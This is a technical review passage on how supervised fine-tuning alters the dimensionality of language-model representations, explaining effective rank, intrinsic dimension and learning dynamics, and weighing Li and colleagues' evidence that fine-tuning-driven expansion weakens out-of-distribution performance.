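# Supervised fine-tuning, the complexity of a model's representations, and generalisation to unfamiliar inputs

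## What supervised fine-tuning changes, and how the dimension of a representation is measured

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained language model further on examples of the answers its developers want. The pretrained model, or base model, has already learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. SFT continues that training on a much smaller set of prompts paired with answers, such as arithmetic problems with worked solutions. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. It therefore also changes the model's representations, the vectors that each layer computes for each token in its context, even for texts that look nothing like the fine-tuning examples.

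Researchers disagree about the direction of that change. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found that SFT spreads representations over more dimensions, and linked this to weaker performance on unfamiliar inputs. Other groups have found that SFT leaves representations with fewer dimensions, or that the number of dimensions is a poor guide to performance. They do not all define "dimension" the same way, so the definitions matter more than usual.

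SFT is one of the main ways developers shape how AI assistants behave, but no set of examples covers everything users will later ask. If developers could use the shape of a model's representations to predict how well it will handle requests unlike its training examples, they could check for problems before release.

### The training objective

Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability to any possible answer y. That probability is a product with one factor per token, each factor being the probability of the token given the prompt and the tokens before it. SFT adjusts the weights θ to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the wanted answer:

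loss = − Σₜ ln P_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A token to which the model gave probability 0.2 adds 1.61 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.9 adds 0.11. Training reduces the total loss over all the examples. Giving a high probability to an equally good answer that differs from the example does not itself lower the loss, which is one reason to suspect that SFT could teach a dataset's incidental patterns along with its substance.

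Two other methods often follow SFT. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference copy of the model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and earns a reward when one passes an automatic check, such as a unit test for code. Li and colleagues studied Tülu 3.1, which the research institute AI2 built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The model went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, so the researchers could measure its representations during each stage.

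Fine-tuning can update every weight, but a common variant, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains far fewer parameters. It freezes the original weight matrices and adds to each chosen matrix a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. The shorter dimension of these thin matrices is the LoRA rank. Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, used LoRA with a rank of 64 for all their fine-tuning. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a correction of that rank has 524,288 trainable parameters, compared with about 16.8 million for an unrestricted correction.

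### From a cloud of vectors to a list of variances

In Llama-3-8B, a representation is a vector of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a space with 4,096 axes. To study the geometry of these representations, researchers run thousands of texts through the model and keep one or more vectors from each. Many researchers keep only the last token's vector. The model processes text from left to right, so this vector can draw on the whole text, and its final-layer version directly determines the prediction of the next token. The resulting cloud of points depends on the texts as well as the model, so the same model produces different clouds for texts from the fine-tuning data and texts from elsewhere.

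The standard way to describe such a cloud starts from its covariance matrix. If F is a table of the M vectors, with one row per text and the average row subtracted from each, the covariance matrix is FᵀF/M. Its entries measure how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. Its eigenvectors, usually called the principal directions, are perpendicular axes fitted to the cloud, and each eigenvalue is the cloud's variance along one of them. In two dimensions, a cigar-shaped cloud has a large eigenvalue along its length and a small one across it, while a round cloud has two equal eigenvalues. Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the variance shares p₁, p₂, and so on, which add up to 1.

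Researchers want a measure of dimension to which directions with little variance contribute little. Simply counting the non-zero eigenvalues doesn't work in practice, because even a little noise makes all of them non-zero.

### Effective rank and its relatives

Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), proposed such a count for use in signal processing. Li and colleagues apply the same idea to variance shares:

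effective rank = exp(− Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The sum inside the brackets is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when they are all equal. Suppose a cloud has four principal directions with variance shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is about 0.94, and its exponential, the effective rank, is about 2.56. If the shares are instead 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the entropy rises to about 1.33 and the effective rank to about 3.79, because the variance is spread more evenly across the four directions.

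Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. It is 1 when all the variation lies along a single direction, and it equals the ordinary rank when the variation is spread equally over all the occupied directions. Rotating the cloud or multiplying every vector by the same constant does not change the effective rank. It can also be fractional. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, illustrates this with four ellipsoids of equal volume, from a sphere to a long thin shape, whose effective dimensionality falls from 3 to 2.5, 2 and 1.5. A value of 2 means that the variation has the same entropy as that of a cloud spread equally over two directions, though the shape need not be a flat disc.

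The participation ratio is similar to the effective rank but uses squares in place of logarithms. It is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, which for variance shares reduces to 1/Σpᵢ². The two example clouds have participation ratios of 1.92 and 3.57. Squaring gives large directions more weight, so the participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank of the same shares. According to *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025), if the participation ratio is 50, for example, the 50 largest directions typically account for 70 to 80% of the variance.

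There is a trap in the naming. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, brought effective rank into the study of learned representations and gave it the name RankMe, which Li and colleagues also use. But Garrido and colleagues, like Roy and Vetterli, take shares of the singular values of the table of vectors, and for a centred cloud these are proportional to the square roots of the variances. Taking square roots evens out the shares and raises the result, as the example clouds show:

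| Variance shares | Effective rank, from variances | Participation ratio | Effective rank, from singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 3.79 | 3.57 | 3.95 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.56 | 1.92 | 3.58 |

A RankMe of 3.58 in one paper and 2.56 in another could therefore describe the same cloud. Even when the formula is the same, Garrido and colleagues advise using RankMe only to compare runs of one training method, because performance also depends on things other than rank.

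The decay exponent, α, is another summary of the same eigenvalues. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) found that in several families of image-recognition networks, the eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest, roughly follow a power law in which the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−α). Li and colleagues report the same pattern in language models. A smaller α means that the eigenvalues decay more slowly, so more dimensions carry appreciable variance. With four dimensions, for example, the effective rank is about 3.46 when α is 1 and about 2.43 when α is 2. Unlike effective rank, α does not grow merely because a model has wider vectors, which helps when comparing models of different sizes.

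The exponent α is hard to estimate reliably. It is measured as the slope of a straight line fitted to the eigenvalues on logarithmic axes, but real spectra are not straight from end to end. In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) point out that the slope can depend on which part of the plot is fitted. They left out the first few eigenvalues and the last tenth as a fixed rule, but still judged the exponent too unstable to keep in their later analysis.

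The measured dimension also depends on the number of texts. A hundred texts cannot reveal more than a hundred directions, however many the model uses. Under simplifying assumptions, Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the participation ratio. When every coordinate of the vectors is available, as in a language model, the reciprocal of the measured value is roughly the reciprocal of the true value plus the reciprocal of the number of texts. By this rule, a cloud with a true participation ratio of 100 would measure about 50 from 100 texts and about 91 from 1,000. Li and colleagues say their own spectral measures need around 10,000 samples. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is meaningful only if both measurements use the same number of texts.

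### Intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbours

All the measures so far fit straight axes to the whole cloud of points, so they can miss curved structure. A sheet of paper rolled into a spiral extends in three directions, so its effective rank can approach 3, but two coordinates are enough to specify any position on the paper. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed close to any one point. Del Giudice stresses that intrinsic dimension and effective dimensionality are different quantities, rather than better or worse estimates of the same one, and that either can be larger. Points scattered over a flat sheet have an intrinsic dimension of 2, but if the sheet is long and narrow, their effective rank is well below 2. When a model changes, one measure can rise while the other falls.

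*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, short for "two nearest neighbours", the estimator used in most studies of intrinsic dimension in language models. For each point, TwoNN uses the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours. This ratio tends to be closer to 1 when the dimension is high, because volume then grows so fast with radius that the second neighbour is usually only slightly further away than the first. If the density of points is roughly constant over that short range, the probability that μ exceeds a value m is m^(−d), where d is the intrinsic dimension, regardless of what the density is. The median ratio is therefore about 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten.

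The procedure follows directly:

1. Compute the distances between all pairs of points.
2. For each point, find r₁ and r₂ and take the ratio μ.
3. Sort the ratios, and for each one record the fraction F of ratios that are no larger.
4. Plot −ln(1 − F) against ln μ and fit a straight line through the origin. The slope is the estimate of d.

Facco and colleagues drop the largest 10% of the ratios before fitting the line, because a few isolated points can shift it substantially. For 2,500 points from a rolled-up sheet, the method gives an estimate of 2.01 with or without trimming. For a deliberately difficult set of points in 20 dimensions, many of them far from the rest, the estimate was 6.05 before trimming and 22.16 after.

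Noise is the harder problem. Facco and colleagues took a flat two-dimensional sheet and jittered its points slightly in 20 further directions. With about 1,000 of the points, they correctly estimated the dimension as 2. With more points, the estimate rose because the nearest neighbours were so close together that the jitter dominated the distances between them. They suggest repeating the estimate on subsamples of different sizes and looking for a range in which it stays constant. Estimates can also be too low. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, found that TwoNN underestimated the dimension of artificial data whose true dimension was known, and Arputharaj and colleagues note a moderate underestimate once the true value passes about 20. Arputharaj and colleagues also found, in 260 image models, that the estimate typically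 varied by 7 or 8% between batches of the same data. A change between two checkpoints (saved copies of a model during training) is therefore more informative than either value alone, provided that the procedure is the same and the change is not tiny.

Janapati and Ji apply TwoNN to the last-token vectors of up to 5,000 prompts, separately at each layer, which gives one dimension estimate per layer. *Less is More* (2025) uses a local version because the dimension of language representations may vary from region to region. It draws on the vectors of all tokens, not just the last one in each text, and samples 60,000 of them in the main experiments. For each sampled token, it runs TwoNN on only that token and its 128 nearest neighbours, and the result is the token's local intrinsic dimension. The published figure is usually the average over tokens. The full distribution is also worth looking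 at, because a change in the average can come from a modest shift everywhere or a large shift in one region.

### Other things called dimension

The spread of a model's representations is easy to confuse with two properties of its weights.

One of these is the rank of a weight matrix, or of a weight update, which is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it. LoRA limits the rank of the update by construction. It does not limit the spread of the resulting representations in the same way, because a low-rank change in an early layer passes through many later layers, which can bend and stretch the cloud in directions that the update did not contain. Researchers also apply dimension measures directly to weight matrices. Hadfield treats a matrix as a cloud of data points and derives that, in an idealised random setting, multiplying a cloud by a square weight matrix produces a cloud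 whose dimension is no higher than the lower of the original cloud's dimension and the matrix's. Other operations inside a network can raise the dimension again.

The other property is the number of parameters that must be free to change for fine-tuning to succeed. It is also called intrinsic dimension, largely because of Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They froze a pretrained model and trained only d numbers, which a fixed random projection turned into changes to all of the model's weights. They looked for the smallest d that reached 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, for example, the target was 76.5%. On a task of judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of parameters, needed only 207 numbers,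 while the smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608.

That result did much to explain why fine-tuning works with so little data, and it helped inspire LoRA. It concerns how hard a task is to learn from a given starting point. It does not determine how widely the representations spread afterwards, because even a few adjustable numbers, projected in this way, move every weight in the model. This is why Janapati and Ji, like *Less is More*, distinguish their own measurements from it.

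### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Inputs are in-distribution when they resemble the fine-tuning data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they differ from it in task, style or source. Researchers usually test in-distribution performance on held-out examples, which are examples from the same dataset that the model did not train on. An OOD test needs a second dataset, and how different that dataset should be is a matter of judgement. The base model's pretraining data also matters. In *Less is More*, Wikipedia text was outside the fine-tuning data but part of the pretraining data, while a set of recent Reddit comments was in neither.

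The simplest test is to compute the loss on the second dataset. Li and colleagues fine-tune a model on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and compute its loss on AlpacaFarm, a separate set of instructions and answers. This test takes little compute and detects small changes, but like the training objective, it measures only how well the model predicts the reference answer. A model that answers correctly in different words will have a high loss, so a rise in OOD loss can reflect a change of style as well as a loss of ability.

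Accuracy on another task is closer to what a user would care about. It requires questions with checkable answers, and the scoring rule affects the outcome. Janapati and Ji, for example, mark a model correct if it gives the first token of the right label a higher probability than the first token of any other label. This avoids penalising a model for rambling, but the model never has to write out an answer.

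Linear probes test the representations directly. The researcher freezes the model, collects its vectors for the new dataset, and trains a simple linear classifier to predict the correct labels from them. Garrido and colleagues trained image networks on the ImageNet collection of photographs, then fitted probes on satellite images, car models and more than 8,000 kinds of plants and animals. Arputharaj and colleagues found a geometric measure that appeared to predict probe accuracy on several datasets, but most of the correlations disappeared when they switched to a nearest-neighbour classifier, because the apparent link had come from the numerical method they used to fit the linear probe. A probe also learns from labelled examples of the new task, which the model never receives when a user asks it something unfamiliar, so a fine-tuned model can keep all the information that a probe needs and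 still give the wrong answer.

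## The view that fine-tuning adds dimensions and fits the quirks of its data

Li and colleagues argue that SFT spreads a model's representations over more dimensions to accommodate individual training examples. They say the added dimensions improve the model's fit to similar inputs, but also let it pick up quirks of the dataset that hurt it on other inputs. Only the claim about spreading rests on a direct measurement of SFT. They support the rest with how the same quantities change during pretraining, a simplified mathematical model, another group's theory of how training on one example affects another, and an experiment with two chat datasets.

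### Effective rank through SFT, DPO and RLVR

To follow Tülu 3.1 through post-training, the team reran AI2's published SFT and DPO recipe with the original settings and saved checkpoints partway through each stage. They ran each checkpoint on 15,000 sequences from FineWeb, a large collection of cleaned English web text, and took the final layer's vector for the last token of each sequence. The effective rank rose steadily throughout SFT, kept rising throughout DPO, and then fell steadily throughout RLVR. The decay exponent α moved the opposite way at each stage, as expected if the variance spreads out and then concentrates.

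Because the team used web text from FineWeb throughout, a change of texts cannot explain the rise. Tülu's SFT data consists of instructions and conversations, so the result shows that SFT changed how the model represents ordinary prose. The measurement does not show whether the vectors for instructions and conversations spread out in the same way.

These results all come from one model with 8 billion parameters and one training recipe. The team repeated their measurements on different subsets of the text, so the choice of sample is unlikely to explain the trend, but they did not repeat Tülu's training with different random seeds.

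### What accompanied expansion during pretraining

Li and colleagues interpret a rise in effective rank as a sign of memorisation, though the link is not obvious. Their interpretation is based largely on what they saw in pretraining. They measured the same quantities at checkpoints from two families of open models: AI2's OLMo-2, at 1 and 7 billion parameters, and EleutherAI's Pythia, at 160 million to 12 billion. In these runs the training loss falls fairly smoothly, while the effective rank collapses, then expands, then contracts.

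The collapse coincides with the first steps of training, while the learning rate is still ramping up. The model's output at this point is close to useless, and after 1,000 steps OLMo-2-7B continues almost any prompt by repeating itself. During the expansion, which the team call "entropy-seeking", the effective rank grows two- to threefold. During the contraction, which they call "compression-seeking", variance concentrates again in the leading directions. OLMo-2-7B goes through further rounds of expansion and contraction late in training. The same broad pattern appears in the intermediate layers, and it holds when the number, length and source of the measurement texts change.

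To find out what the models were learning in each phase, the team compared them with an "∞-gram" model, which uses lookup instead of a neural network. For each token of an answer, the ∞-gram model finds the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that also occurs in the pretraining data, and predicts the next token from what followed that run there. The team measured memorisation as the rank correlation between the two models' probabilities on answers from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. In about 89% of cases the matching run was five tokens or shorter, so a high correlation means that the language model is reproducing the statistics of short phrases in its training data rather than reproducing whole documents.

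In the Pythia models, this correlation rose throughout the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the expansion and the contraction. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed low until about the time the correlation stopped rising and then climbed sharply, so most of the gain came during the contraction. Li and colleagues suggest that TriviaQA, unlike SciQ, depends on combining information across a long context, and that models learn to do this mainly during the contraction.

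They also found that checkpoints with a lower effective rank tended to score higher on SciQ, with correlations ranging from −0.62 for OLMo-2-1B to −0.89 for Pythia-6.9B. These correlations are weak evidence that effective rank influences the score, because nearly everything in a model changes during pretraining, and two quantities that both drift over time will correlate whether or not one affects the other. The timing of the TriviaQA gains is more informative because it links a particular change in geometry to a particular change in ability, but it doesn't establish that one caused the other.

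The argument about SFT is an analogy with pretraining. Expansion coincided with learning short, local patterns during pretraining, and SFT also produces expansion, so SFT may also store local patterns, this time from the instruction data. Computing the ∞-gram correlation during Tülu's SFT would have been the closest check on this analogy, but the team did not do it.

### How much the small directions matter

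Li and colleagues also tested which directions a model needs to answer questions. They removed either the largest principal directions of its representations or everything else, then measured accuracy on SciQ. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 0.25.

| Model | All directions | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
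| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.225 | 0.318 | 0.849 | 0.835 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.202 | 0.327 | 0.893 | 0.906 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.155 | 0.308 | 0.966 | 0.970 |

Pythia-1B does no better than guessing when it keeps only the ten directions with the most variance, but removing those ten does not hurt its performance. The information needed to answer these questions therefore lies almost entirely in directions that each carry little variance, which is a good reason to measure the whole spectrum and not just its largest entries. This result also gives some support to the idea that additional dimensions can hold useful detail.

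However, the same result makes effective rank harder to interpret. A cloud with 2,048 directions whose eigenvalues follow a power law with an exponent of 1 has an effective rank of about 280. Removing the ten largest directions raises that to about 770, because the remaining variance is spread much more evenly. If Pythia-1B's spectrum is similar, its effective rank could more than double with no effect on its SciQ score. Effective rank can rise because small directions gain variance or because large ones lose it, and the ablation suggests that these changes could have quite different consequences. The headline result for Tülu does not distinguish between them.

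### A linear model of expansion and contraction

Pretraining and SFT both minimise cross-entropy loss, the negative log-likelihood of the next token. Li and colleagues asked whether this loss alone could produce the phases, without anything specific to transformers, the type of network used in language models. They studied a model simple enough to analyse by hand. It multiplies the input by a matrix to get a representation, then multiplies this by a second matrix, W, to get a score for each possible token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

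To simplify further, they replaced the loss with a linear approximation and assumed that all inputs are perpendicular to one another, so that learning from one input does not change the representation of another. They call the assumption of perpendicular inputs unrealistic but a useful place to start.

Let F be the table of representations, with one row per example, and let E be the table of errors. Each entry of E is the probability that the model gives to a token, minus 1 if that token is the correct one. With learning rate η, gradient descent then changes the two tables at the rates

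dF/dt = −η E Wᵀ and dW/dt = −η Fᵀ E

A token that appears in many examples contributes many rows of similar errors, and these add up. The model therefore learns to separate frequent tokens before rare ones.

The second result concerns the singular values of F, which measure how far the table of representations extends along each of its main axes. If F and W start out balanced, in the sense that FᵀF equals WWᵀ, they remain balanced, and the i-th singular value σᵢ obeys

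dσᵢ/dt = −η gᵢ σᵢ

where gᵢ measures how well the current errors line up with axis i. Large directions therefore tend to grow fastest. If the errors line up equally well with two axes, and one singular value is twice the other, it also grows at twice the speed.

Growth in proportion to size can stretch every axis of the cloud by the same factor, so the cloud narrows only if the errors also align better with the dominant axis. This eventually happens in the team's simulation. Frequent tokens separate first, and the main axes of F and W align. The representations then expand as the model becomes more confident about the frequent tokens, and the effective rank rises. Rare tokens separate last. By then there are more tokens to distinguish than dimensions, so the model reuses existing directions. The dominant direction takes most of the new information, and the effective rank falls.

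The controls show that the contraction depends on the token frequencies, the number of dimensions and the loss function. The effective rank keeps rising when all tokens are equally frequent, or when the representation has nearly as many dimensions as there are tokens (three dimensions for four tokens in the simulation). When squared error replaces cross-entropy, the representations expand and soon level off, and if the token frequencies are skewed, the model learns only the most frequent tokens.

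This is a neat result for pretraining because it shows that one unchanging objective can widen representations and later narrow them. It explains much less about SFT. Real instruction data also has skewed token frequencies, and a language model's vocabulary is far larger than the number of dimensions in its vectors, so both conditions for contraction hold during SFT. The linear model doesn't explain why SFT should stop at expansion. The bound on early growth also assumes a model that gives every token about the same probability, whereas SFT begins with a model that already predicts text well. Finally, the team assumed away any influence of one example on another by making the inputs perpendicular, but their account of SFT is about that influence.

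### Learning one example at a time

That account borrows from Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, who asked how one training step on a prompt xᵤ changes the model's prediction for some other prompt xₒ. For a small learning rate, and for answers of a single token, the change in the log-probabilities is approximately

Δ log π(xₒ) ≈ −η A(xₒ) K(xₒ, xᵤ) G(xᵤ, yᵤ)

G is the error on the training example, which is the model's predicted probabilities minus the target answer yᵤ. K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, describes how far a correction made for xᵤ carries over to xₒ. It is the product of the gradients of the model's scores on the two prompts, taken with respect to all the weights. K is large if the two sets of scores depend on the weights in similar ways, and close to zero if they depend on different weights or on the same weights in unrelated ways. It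 therefore measures how similar the two inputs are for this model. A converts the change in scores that results from the correction into a change in log-probabilities.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Training it on a picture of a 4 raises the probability it assigns to "4" for other pictures of a 4, but also for pictures of a 9, because the network represents the two digits similarly. The probability hardly changes for pictures of dissimilar digits.

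A simple example is a language model with two prompts, one asking for a sum and one asking for a capital city. For each prompt, the model gives either a bare answer or, with probability 0.2, an answer with an explanation. One training step rewards the explanation on the sum, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a kernel value of 10 between the sum prompt and itself. The error is 0.8, so the score for explaining rises by 0.1 × 10 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the probability rises from 0.2 to about 0.36. The effect on the capital-city prompt depends on the kernel value between the two prompts. If that value is 8, the probability of an explanation rises to about 0.32, almost as much as for the sum, but if it is 0.5, the probability rises only to about 0.21.

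In a table of kernel values with a row and a column for each example, the diagonal holds each example's effect on itself. In a near-diagonal kernel, all the other values are small, as in the second case. Li and colleagues propose that SFT works roughly this way. On their reading, the expansion of the representations "points to" a near-diagonal kernel, and the model learns its examples one at a time instead of learning something they share. This would improve its performance on familiar inputs but risk overfitting.

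Neither paper derives the link between a wider cloud and a near-diagonal kernel, but one might expect it from how the model's last layer works. The gradient of a token's score with respect to that token's output weights is the final representation. The last layer's contribution to the kernel is therefore the dot product of the two representations, which is zero when they are perpendicular. A set of perpendicular vectors of equal length has about the highest effective rank possible for a set of its size. So if SFT moved the representations of different examples into separate directions, it would raise the effective rank and push the kernel towards the diagonal.

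Li and colleagues need the reverse inference, which is weaker. They subtract the average vector before computing effective rank, but the kernel is computed without that subtraction. If all the representations share one large component and differ only in small ones, the centred representations can be very high-dimensional even though every pair of examples has a large dot product. A training step on any example would then affect all of them. Computing the kernel would settle the matter, but the team inferred its shape from the expansion instead.

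They also describe the expansion as evidence for "lazy" learning, in which the weights move so little that the kernel stays almost constant during training. Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2025) give theoretical support for treating some fine-tuning this way. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, they found that fine-tuning becomes equivalent to learning with a fixed kernel when an explicit penalty keeps the weights close to their pretrained values. But a kernel can easily be constant without being near-diagonal, and vice versa. A strictly constant kernel also fits poorly with a large expansion, because the kernel depends partly on the dot products between representations, which generally change when the cloud changes shape. Ren and Sutherland say that constancy may be too strong an assumption for language models, and their analysis needs only the relative influence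 of one example on the others to be fairly stable.

### What the kernel framework shows about real fine-tuning

Ren and Sutherland's experiments bear on the claim more directly than their equations do. They fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples from Anthropic-HH or from UltraFeedback, another collection of prompts with preferred and less preferred answers. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the probability of the wanted answer and of many alternatives, including rewordings of the wanted answer, a version with its words shuffled, the less preferred answer, and answers to other questions.

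Some of the results look like learning one example at a time. The probability of the wanted answer rose throughout training, while the probability of reworded versions with the same meaning rose a little and then fell, even though they were also good answers. Ren and Sutherland explain this as two opposing pressures. Training on an answer puts upward pressure on the probability of similar answers, but because probabilities must add up to 1, it also puts downward pressure on every other answer. As the model fits the example better, the error G shrinks and the upward pressure weakens until the downward pressure is stronger. The probability of shuffled answers fell from the start because they have too little in common with normal text to benefit from the upward pressure.

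Other results show that training on one example also affects the model's responses to others, which could not happen if the kernel were strictly diagonal. Ren and Sutherland measured the probability of the target answer to one training question as a response to a different training question. This probability kept rising, though more slowly than for the correct pairing, so the model was learning to give that answer partly regardless of the question. They suggest that this may be why SFT can increase some kinds of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases that belong to another.

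Form also seems to affect what spreads as much as content does. Rewordings of the wanted answer that kept its format but changed its meaning usually ended up more probable than those that kept its meaning but changed its format. The models also treated texts written by ChatGPT as very similar, however much their meanings differed. Ren and Sutherland are tentative about both findings. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that extends the framework, names overfitting to spurious patterns as one of the main risks of fine-tuning. For example, if human raters consistently prefer long or polished answers, a model may learn to treat length as a mark of correctness.

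These findings support the general view that SFT fits the quirks of its data, but they are harder to reconcile with a near-diagonal kernel. In the two-prompt example, a near-zero kernel value means that what the model learns about the sum, including its quirks, has almost no effect on its response to the capital-city prompt. Learning confined to single examples would explain why the benefits of SFT fail to reach unfamiliar inputs. It would not explain why SFT makes a model worse on them, which requires something learned from the training examples to carry over. The idea that a dataset's style carries over but its substance does not would fit both sets of results better, although Li and colleagues do not put it this way.

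### The test on two chat datasets

To test whether expansion goes with weaker performance on unfamiliar inputs, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a series of OLMo-2-1B checkpoints on Anthropic-HH. AI2 has released checkpoints of this model from the whole of pretraining. Anthropic-HH contains pairs of answers for training preference models, so the team kept only the preferred answer to each prompt, about 161,000 examples in total. They treat this as a testbed and note that it is not a recommended use of the data in practice. Each run lasted two epochs (passes through the data), and they repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

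They then computed the loss on 10,000 held-out sequences from Anthropic-HH and 10,000 from AlpacaFarm. Models fine-tuned from later checkpoints had a steadily lower loss on Anthropic-HH, but on AlpacaFarm their loss stopped improving or became slightly worse. They write in the text that this loss increases, but in the captions that it saturates or gets slightly worse. Longer pretraining therefore stopped helping on unfamiliar data, but the test showed no collapse.

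Because loss depends heavily on wording, the team also compared the models' written answers. They fine-tuned a second copy of each checkpoint on AlpacaFarm, which is close in style to the prompts of AlpacaEval, a standard test of chat models. Both copies started from the same weights, so any difference between them had to come from fine-tuning. Both answered the AlpacaEval prompts, and another language model, Cohere's Command A, judged which answer was better, with a correction for such judges' tendency to favour longer answers. The copy trained on Anthropic-HH won about 14% of the comparisons with early checkpoints and about 9% with late ones.

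A win rate of 50% would mean that the two datasets produced equally good assistants, so the Anthropic-HH copies were losing badly from the start, and the gap then grew. Li and colleagues conclude that the choice of fine-tuning data has a stronger effect on a model that has had more pretraining. The base model's effective rank rose over the same checkpoints, and they connect this rise to the growing gap.

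The team also compared each model fine-tuned on Anthropic-HH with the one fine-tuned on the same data from the final checkpoint. Models from late in pretraining won nearly half the time, so they were about as good at conversation as the final version, and the results do not fit a simple pattern of decline. The team describe a trade-off in which longer pretraining makes the base model more capable but also more sensitive to whatever data it is trained on next. Their comparisons vary the amount of pretraining, which changes much besides the effective rank, so they cannot show that the added dimensions caused the sensitivity.

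### DPO, RLVR and the cost of contraction

If expansion reflects the storing of particular examples, other training methods should affect the geometry in their own ways. Li and colleagues attribute the continued expansion under DPO to the form of its loss. If a and b are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, the loss for the pair is −ln(eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ)), where an answer's score is the scaled log-ratio of the model's probability to the reference model's. This is the form of a contrastive loss with a single non-matching item. Contrastive losses train a network to pick out a matching item from among non-matching ones. Researchers working on images had already found that this training makes representations more complex, as the network finds new directions to distinguish the items by.

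RLVR shrinks the effective rank, and the team looked for a matching change in behaviour. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, on AMC-23, a set of problems from American mathematics competitions. They estimated it from 512 answers per problem. With 16 attempts, the model after 2,400 steps of RLVR beat the DPO model it started from. But with 256 attempts, both the DPO model and a checkpoint from partway through RLVR beat the 2,400-step model.

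A small example shows how the order can reverse. Suppose that before RLVR a model solves one problem in 5% of its attempts and another in 1%, and that after RLVR it solves the first in 50% and never solves the second. With 16 attempts per problem, its average chance of solving a problem at least once rises from about 35% to 50%. With 256 attempts, that chance falls from about 96% to 50%.

Li and colleagues take their result as a sign that a higher effective rank helps a model search through different solutions. In their account, expansion is associated with more varied answers as well as with memorising instructions, a more balanced view than the SFT results alone would suggest. Contraction makes a model more dependable but also limits the range of solutions it produces. However, the comparison covers only one model and one set of problems, and RLVR differs from SFT in its data, its objective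 and its place at the end of the training sequence. Any of these differences could affect the variety of answers independently of effective rank.

### The limits the authors set

Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational" and say that causal claims would need further work. They also acknowledge that their largest model has 12 billion parameters, that all the models they studied were trained mainly on English with standard objectives, and that their theory covers only linear representations. The computation needed for the measurements grows with the square of the number of dimensions in the model's vectors, which makes it hard to extend the work much further.

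Li and colleagues word several claims more cautiously in the NeurIPS version than in the preprint. In the preprint, SFT "drives" expansion, and the changes in geometry explain the changes in behaviour. In the NeurIPS version, SFT "typically drives" expansion, and the geometry only potentially explains the behaviour. The preprint also presents SFT as continuing the expansion seen in pretraining, while the NeurIPS version says only that SFT produces a similar expansion. The later wording is safer because it does not imply that a single process is continuing. The abstract is the same in both versions and still states without qualification that SFT and DPO improve performance on familiar data "while degrading out-of-distribution robustness".

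## The view that narrowing is a sign of learning and a later rise a sign of overfitting

Li and colleagues treat a rise in dimension as a sign that a model is storing individual examples. Other researchers also link a rise to memorisation but find that it comes later. In their experiments, a model that is learning well first represents its data with fewer dimensions, and the dimension rises again only if training continues into overfitting. *Less is More*, by Benjamin Ruppik and colleagues, who followed several small language models through training, makes the fullest case for this view. Janapati and Ji saw a similar but less regular pattern in larger models.

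### A pattern first seen with wrong labels

The idea of a fall followed by a rise comes from image recognition. In *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018), Ma, Wang and colleagues trained networks to classify handwritten digits and small photographs. In some runs every label was correct, and in others they replaced 40% of the labels with random wrong ones. During training they tracked the local intrinsic dimension of 1,280 test images in the second-to-last layer.

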